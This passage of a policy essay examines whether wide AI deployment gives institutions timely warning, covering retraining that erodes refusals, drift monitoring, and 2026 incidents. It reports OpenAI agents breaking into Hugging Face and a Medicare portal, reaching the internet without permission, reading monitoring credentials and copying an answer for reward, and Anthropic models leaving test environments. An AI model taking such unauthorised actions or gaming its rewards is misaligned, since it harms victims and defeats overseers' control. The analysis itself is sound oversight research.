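Rules based on training compute can miss all of these changes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and Wilf-Townsend notes that California's SB 53 also uses a compute threshold. Retraining can take far less compute. If each of the 100 examples in the experiment by Guo and colleagues was 300 tokens long, five passes would come to 150,000 tokens. Training takes about six calculations per weight per token, so retraining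 eight billion weights would have taken roughly 7 × 10¹⁵ calculations, less than a billionth of the EU threshold.

A single test before release misses changes that happen afterwards, and repeating the full test after every update is hardly possible. METR needs a week or two for a time-horizon evaluation, and a shared model updated daily would go through 7 to 14 versions in that time. A developer that kept separate weights for each of 10,000 customers and updated them weekly would produce 520,000 versions a year.

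*In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls the loss of certification the main cost of learning after release, because benchmark reports, security reviews and official approvals all refer to one exact set of weights. It proposes limiting the model's learning to changes so small that the compressed file the developer ships stays the same. This would be convenient for everyone who relies on the file, but a regulator who checked only the file would not see that the model had learned.

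The AI Act deals with learning systems mainly in its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. A provider must show that such a system complies before selling it, and again after any substantial modification. If the system continues to learn, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. The provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the system's later inputs, and monitor the system throughout its life. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) notes that medical regulators accept similar advance plans for changes to AI software.

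Such a plan suits a credit model whose provider can say which numbers will change and by how much, but it suits unplanned drift less well. A change that nobody predicted falls outside the plan and could require a new assessment, but only if somebody notices it. An owner who retrains a general-purpose model will usually not have the Act's duties for such models, because the European Commission's guidelines treat a modifier as a provider only when the retraining uses roughly a third or more of the original compute.

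Liability could fill part of the gap, though it is hard to say who should bear it. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that carefully prevents racial discrimination, a software firm that retrains the model for insurers, and an insurance agent whose daily use gradually makes it discriminate. The agent caused the change but understands it least. The column in Mint proposes that the developer's responsibility end once its safeguards can withstand continued learning, much as an electricity supplier's ends at the meter, and that whoever uses the model be strictly liable after that. This would give users a strong reason to test their systems, but an owner who trained a model on a few thousand harmless documents would be unlikely to suspect that it had stopped refusing harmful requests. Any court case would also come after the harm.

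### Keeping watch on a model that learns

One remedy is a drift limit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that deployed models stay within a measurable distance of the version testers examined, and be retested automatically if they exceed that limit. If this worked, the first credible sign of danger would come within days of a change instead of after an incident.

The measurements are noisy, however. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, put 440 unsafe requests to each of 150 retrained versions of two small models. In the most extreme case, training on the same data with the same settings gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending only on the random numbers used. Chance alone would sometimes push a model past a limit of five points, while a limit of 15 would miss real damage.

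The risk of approving a bad update also grows with repeated testing. If each check has a 5% chance of passing a bad update, the chance that at least one of a hundred bad updates gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* describes a better procedure for AI systems that do statistical analysis. The developer freezes each proposed update, tests it on freshly simulated data and keeps the total chance of ever approving an invalid version below a fixed limit. The method relies on simulated data whose right answer is known, so it fits the most dangerous abilities poorly. For example, nobody can simulate whether a model's advice would help a stranger make a virus. Strict checks also reject useful updates, as *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) warns in the case of robots, and a developer whose safety checks block improvements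 will want looser ones.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose forecasting instead. Evaluators would put copies of a system through long periods of simulated use, pause the learning at intervals to test abilities and behaviour, and train a monitor to predict how a deployed copy will change. A good forecast would lengthen the warning time because it would come before the change, while the other remedies detect a change only after it has happened. Forecasting may prove impossible, because small differences in what two copies experience could grow until the copies behave very differently, as small differences do in weather. Even a hundred harmless simulations would not rule out a rare path to a harmful result. Their fallback is to pause or reverse the learning when the monitor can no longer predict its course.

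Logs of what a model learned and when would shorten the recognition lag, though they would rarely produce an earlier warning sign. After an incident, investigators could find the update responsible, check which other customers received it and go back to an earlier version. Some evaluations already compare a model with a known starting point. *Thomson* (2026), discussing an institution that continues training an existing model, argues that testers must establish what changed as well as how good the result is. But where each customer has its own weights, a detailed log would reveal much about the customer's business, and many firms would refuse to share it.

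Developers could also keep the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour fixed and let only other parts learn. This looks a little more feasible because Guo and colleagues found that the damage to refusals was concentrated in a few layers. But low-rank adaptation already leaves the original weights unchanged, and refusals still eroded. Keeping the safe parts fixed also wouldn't stop the model's abilities from growing. If the model became much better at hacking, a user who got round its refusals would gain more, even if the refusals themselves hadn't weakened. At best, this approach would keep part of the original test valid for longer. The Oxford initiative hopes that researchers will learn to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, but concedes that the tools don't exist yet.

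In his August essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that governments shouldn't lock in safety rules now, because nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year. If a model updates every day, the moment between training and deployment is no longer special, and a law built around it would entrench an outdated approach. He thinks governments that want to check AI companies should inspect them monthly or quarterly instead.

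Such inspections suit a shared model, but with quarterly visits a dangerous change could go unseen for up to three months, and for six weeks on average. A three-month delay would use up the whole margin in the illustrative 24-month case. With monthly visits, the delay would use up at most a third of it. Inspectors could examine only a sample of separate customer weights, and they would never see most models that owners retrain.

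Patel is right about detailed technical rules, as the compute thresholds illustrate. His argument is weaker against a law that gives a regulator lasting powers to enter premises, demand logs and order a pause, and lets it revise the tests as the technology changes. In the same illustrative case, already having the law in place saved eight months, more than any inspection schedule could recover.

Testing just before release also remains important for a model whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can inspect or recall the copies afterwards, so any warning evaluators get about them has to come before release. The useful test at that point is to retrain the model as its future owners might, on both ordinary and dangerous data, and measure the resulting abilities and behaviour. Some evaluators already do this.

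## Whether warnings would be acted on in time

A test result or an inspector's report protects people only if somebody acts on it. Premise 5 is that institutions will act on what they see before stopping becomes infeasible. The incidents of 2026 provide real delays to compare with the invented ones in the earlier examples. Those incidents were a fairly easy test of the premise, because the damage was small and the company responsible could switch off its own agents.

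### Two break-ins

OpenAI had signs of trouble about six weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that around the end of May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

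The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely culprits on 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. On 19 July, the agents had begun using a recently published flaw to break into OpenAI's own systems. Measured from the end of May, OpenAI had about six weeks of warning before the attack but took nearly eight to recognise the danger, which left no time to choose a response.

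The other break-in took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later.

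The table counts days from the start of each break-in.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arose | Internal cyber evaluation | Internal research task, among evaluation and training runs |
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identifies its agents as the cause | 20 July (9 days) | By 12 August (54 days) |
| The victim knows | By 16 July (5 days) | 11 September (84 days) |
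| The public knows of OpenAI's part | 21 July (10 days) | 24 September (97 days) |
| First move by politicians | Bill in Congress, 23 July | Taskforce and investigation, 24 September |

Neither break-in arose from a customer's use of a released product, so neither supports the argument that wide deployment provides the warning. The Medicare breach might never have surfaced if Hugging Face hadn't noticed its own intruders. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI started its review of old runs after the July attack on Hugging Face, and that Australia's systems had missed the breach, a failure that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised to investigate. If OpenAI had noticed the breach the day it happened, it would have had a plain example of an agent breaking into a real system three weeks before that attack. The Tribune's *OpenAI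 resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### Pauses and proposals

OpenAI reacted quickly once it understood what had happened. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company immediately paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use internet tools. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models. This time it had teams of AI agents attack its research environment, fixed the weaknesses they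 found and resumed training after 11 days, on 1 October.

NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported the restart, which was announced on 23 October. For three weeks before then, outsiders could reasonably have believed the pause was still on.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that less than two months later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that beat AISI's hardest cyber range.

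Anthropic paused some of its work after its models took unauthorised actions during tests, but by September it had resumed most of it under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It later delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. In an essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei explains that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He considers this a substantial delay in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

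Governments moved more slowly. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies agreed to dates for some of it only on 3 December. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that they will hire external auditors by the end of December and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The January deadline is more than six months after OpenAI admitted its part in the July attack.

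| Response | Binding? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer training pauses | No | Over by 28 August |
| OpenAI's September pause | No | Over after 11 days |
| Withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Successor released on 17 November |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No | Due to end in January |
| White House accord | No | First deadlines on 31 December |
| AI Kill Switch Act and FRONTIER Act | Yes, if passed | Before Congress |
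| Australian AI safety law | Yes, if passed | Planned for 2027 |

The AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would make developers report incidents within 15 days and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems offered to other parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack that prompted the bill began in a test, and an unreleased model drove most of it, so the bill would probably not have applied.

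The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Its sponsors disagree about whether it should override stricter state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Democratic author was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican partner.

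A Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days cleared a House committee without dissent in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". The EU's AI Act is binding, but a law that entered into force on 27 July postponed its duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties wouldn't have covered agents escaping from a test.

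The measures that changed what companies did in 2026 were therefore voluntary, and the companies decided when to end them. The changes that lasted were those that let development continue more safely, such as stricter isolation, closer monitoring and a ban on internet access during frontier training. This is a better record than a sceptic might have predicted, but the companies were correcting faults in their own security, which they had strong commercial reasons to do.

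### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general obstacle in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change it cheaply but can't tell what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, when refiners had just begun adding lead. By the time researchers had firm evidence that ordinary exposure harmed children, refineries and engines around the world relied on leaded petrol, and the United States took more than twenty years to remove lead from road fuel.

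Deployment-bound progress makes this dilemma worse, because the wider use that reveals an AI system's faults also makes more people depend on it. Suppose the AI bookkeeper has a serious fault that appears on average once in 10,000 firm-years of use. By the rule of three, its developer needs about 30,000 firm-years to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. With 1,000 customer firms, the developer can easily withdraw the product but may wait 30 years for the evidence. With 30,000, the fault will probably appear within a year, but withdrawing the product would then leave 30,000 firms needing another way to do their books.

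Stopping also becomes harder for each firm, as in the earlier example of the hospital group that had let its billing staff go, which gives firms a reason to resist. If the tile importer's bank had tied the firm's credit to daily figures that only the AI system could produce, the importer would oppose any order to switch the system off, even if it accepted that the danger was real.

AI companies have a larger stake in continuing. Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The same filing disclosed a pause of more than a month to protect model weights from theft, perhaps the delay that Amodei later described. Once a developer is publicly traded, its directors will have to explain every such pause to shareholders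 who lose money from it. But the filing also disclosed a good deal about Anthropic's failed tests, including sessions in which models spent between 10 and 34 hours outside their test environments. Some of this information became public because of rules on selling shares, which were not written with AI in mind.

The spread of AI also creates opponents. In one exit poll from the November 2026 elections, 56% of US voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. This gives some support to Erdil and Barnett's prediction that public opinion will shift as AI becomes disruptive. But politicians acted first on the effects voters could see. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protection for electricity customers from the costs of data centres, while the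 AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee. Protecting customers from those costs may do little to stop a dangerous training run.

### Correcting mistakes as they appear

Optimists such as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people have usually managed new technologies by fixing faults as they appeared, and that AI developers have done the same so far. The response to ozone depletion supports their view. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Researchers reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit the gases. Dependence on the gases didn't prevent the agreement, partly because few companies made them and substitutes were feasible.

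The events of 2026 also fit the optimists' account fairly well. The Medicare agent saw aggregate statistics and file names but apparently no patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI's later tests on its own research environment exposed previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which it reported to the software's maintainers. OpenAI found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

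Correction of this kind works if people survive the mistake, can find its cause and can still change the system. The July attack was survivable, but the other two conditions came uncomfortably close to not being met. The agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including sensor credentials from the security monitoring tool it uses to notice such attacks. Training had also taught some of the bad behaviour, and each round of training can make a fault worse if the scoring rewards it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead broke into the original, copied the answer and received a full reward. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a failure of alignment as much as a failure of security.

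OpenAI could still investigate and repair the system because its agents were apparently trying to complete an evaluation, not to keep the access they had gained. A more capable system with longer-term aims might use the same access to block the repair. Yudkowsky and Soares fear roughly this when they argue that engineers get only one try. Some failures would be beyond repair even if the AI had no aims of its own, for example if a model helped someone release a contagious virus.

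The optimists' track record of successful corrections is good evidence about faults that people can survive, but much weaker evidence about faults they can't, because it can't include a failure that left nobody to correct it. Experience with weaker systems would still help if dangerous faults first appeared in milder forms. The message board suggests that some do, though OpenAI's staff didn't act on it in time.

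### Losing influence one step at a time

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how a catastrophe could happen without an attack. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, that need weakens, and institutions may drift away from human interests without anyone intending it.

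The tile importer pays $2,000 a month for its AI bookkeeper. If a human bookkeeper costs $60,000 a year, the firm saves $36,000, and a rival that keeps its human staff has to charge more or earn less. Every importer therefore has a reason to switch. After some years few people understand the trade's accounts, though no importer set out to cause that. Similarly, a government could come to raise most of its revenue from AI companies instead of from taxes on wages. It would then have less reason to listen to its citizens, like some states that live on oil. Companies that run on AI could spend their profits on opposing limits on AI, and voters might rely on AI systems to tell them what those limits would do.

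Deployment would give people more warning of this danger than of any other, because it requires AI to spread through the economy, which probably takes years, and it happens in public and in small steps. The first four premises would more or less hold, but the danger could still go uncorrected because each step benefits whoever takes it and no alarming incident marks the point of no return. The lags would matter less than the lack of anyone with both a reason to stop and the power to do so.

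Critics can reply that people would still have votes and property, and could use AI to monitor their governments. Societies have also banned profitable practices before, such as child labour. The data so far show nothing close to a general loss of human work, since employment in the Stanford payroll study grew even in the occupations most exposed to AI. These are good reasons to think that voters could still act today, but weaker reasons to think they could act after 20 years, because governments will depend on them less by then if the argument is right.

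### How much evidence should come first

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures adopted early on thin evidence may prove useless or harmful, but firm evidence may arrive too late.

People with the same evidence can disagree about whether to act partly because they would bear different shares of the harm. Acting is worthwhile if p × L > C, where p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the harm that acting would prevent and C is the cost of acting. Suppose, with invented figures, that a training pause costs a developer $2 billion and would prevent $200 billion of harm to the world if the danger is real. For society, the pause is worthwhile if the probability exceeds 1%. If the developer would suffer only $10 billion of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the pause is worthwhile for the developer only if the probability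 exceeds 20%. A developer can therefore be sincere about safety and still require far more evidence than the public would.

Acting on a warning can have downsides beyond lost revenue. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that strict limits aimed at speculative dangers could create another risk by concentrating AI in a few hands. They prefer measures that make society more resilient whatever AI turns out to be able to do. This is sensible for dangers that defences can absorb, but making computer networks more resilient would not protect people from a biological virus.

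It also makes sense to require less evidence for actions that are easy to take and reverse than for disruptive ones. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff let the evaluation run on, although pausing it would have caused little disruption. The company has since shifted the burden of proof to those who want to continue, even if the evidence is no stronger than it was in June. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the on-call teams have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity.

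OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. A company in a close race will be tempted to reduce the monitoring or allow more exceptions.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Hugging Face attack would probably not have met that standard, since nobody was in danger of dying. A high standard is reasonable for shutting down a whole company, but the bill would be more useful if less serious findings were enough for more limited orders, such as preserving logs, admitting investigators or pausing a single project.

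Amodei's six-week delay shows that a company will sometimes act without an incident. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz is unimpressed because he considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate and thinks its strategy of leading by example encourages others to race too. Competition also limited the delay. However strong its evidence, a company with a three-month lead can't pause for six months without losing that lead unless its rivals pause too.

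### What could be settled beforehand

The public learned of the Medicare breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to find it and another 29 to report it, and the Australian government announced it 14 days later. Agreements made in advance would shorten these intervals by very different amounts. A 15-day reporting deadline, as in the AI Kill Switch Act and the failed Utah bill, would have brought OpenAI's email forward by two weeks, to 27 August. A named contact on call in each government could have removed most of the nine days it took the news to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

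Neither would have shortened the 54 days, since a reporting deadline starts only when somebody discovers the breach. Shortening that interval means monitoring agents while they work. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests that give tools to its stronger models, though it was already monitoring some runs before July.

Governments and developers could also agree on investigators before they need them. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine the root causes of serious misbehaviour by AI agents, including whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish basic facts. If contracts and access were already arranged, investigators could start within days.

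Any emergency power should cover training, testing and internal use, because the incidents of 2026 began there. Fixed triggers give companies a reason to look less hard for problems, because finding one would force them to stop. The auditors promised in the White House accord could check how hard a company is looking, but they couldn't make it stop, because the accord is voluntary.

Collingridge's remedy was to choose technologies, and ways of using them, that stay easy to change. For AI this would mean paying to maintain the ability to work without it. The tile importer could close its books by hand for one month each year, and a hospital could regularly run its admissions for a day without the scheduling system. Each would find out which skills it had lost while it could still hire someone to restore them. Because these exercises cost money, a firm that skipped them could undercut one that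 didn't, so a regulator would have to require them of every firm in an industry, probably starting with hospitals, banks and power grids.
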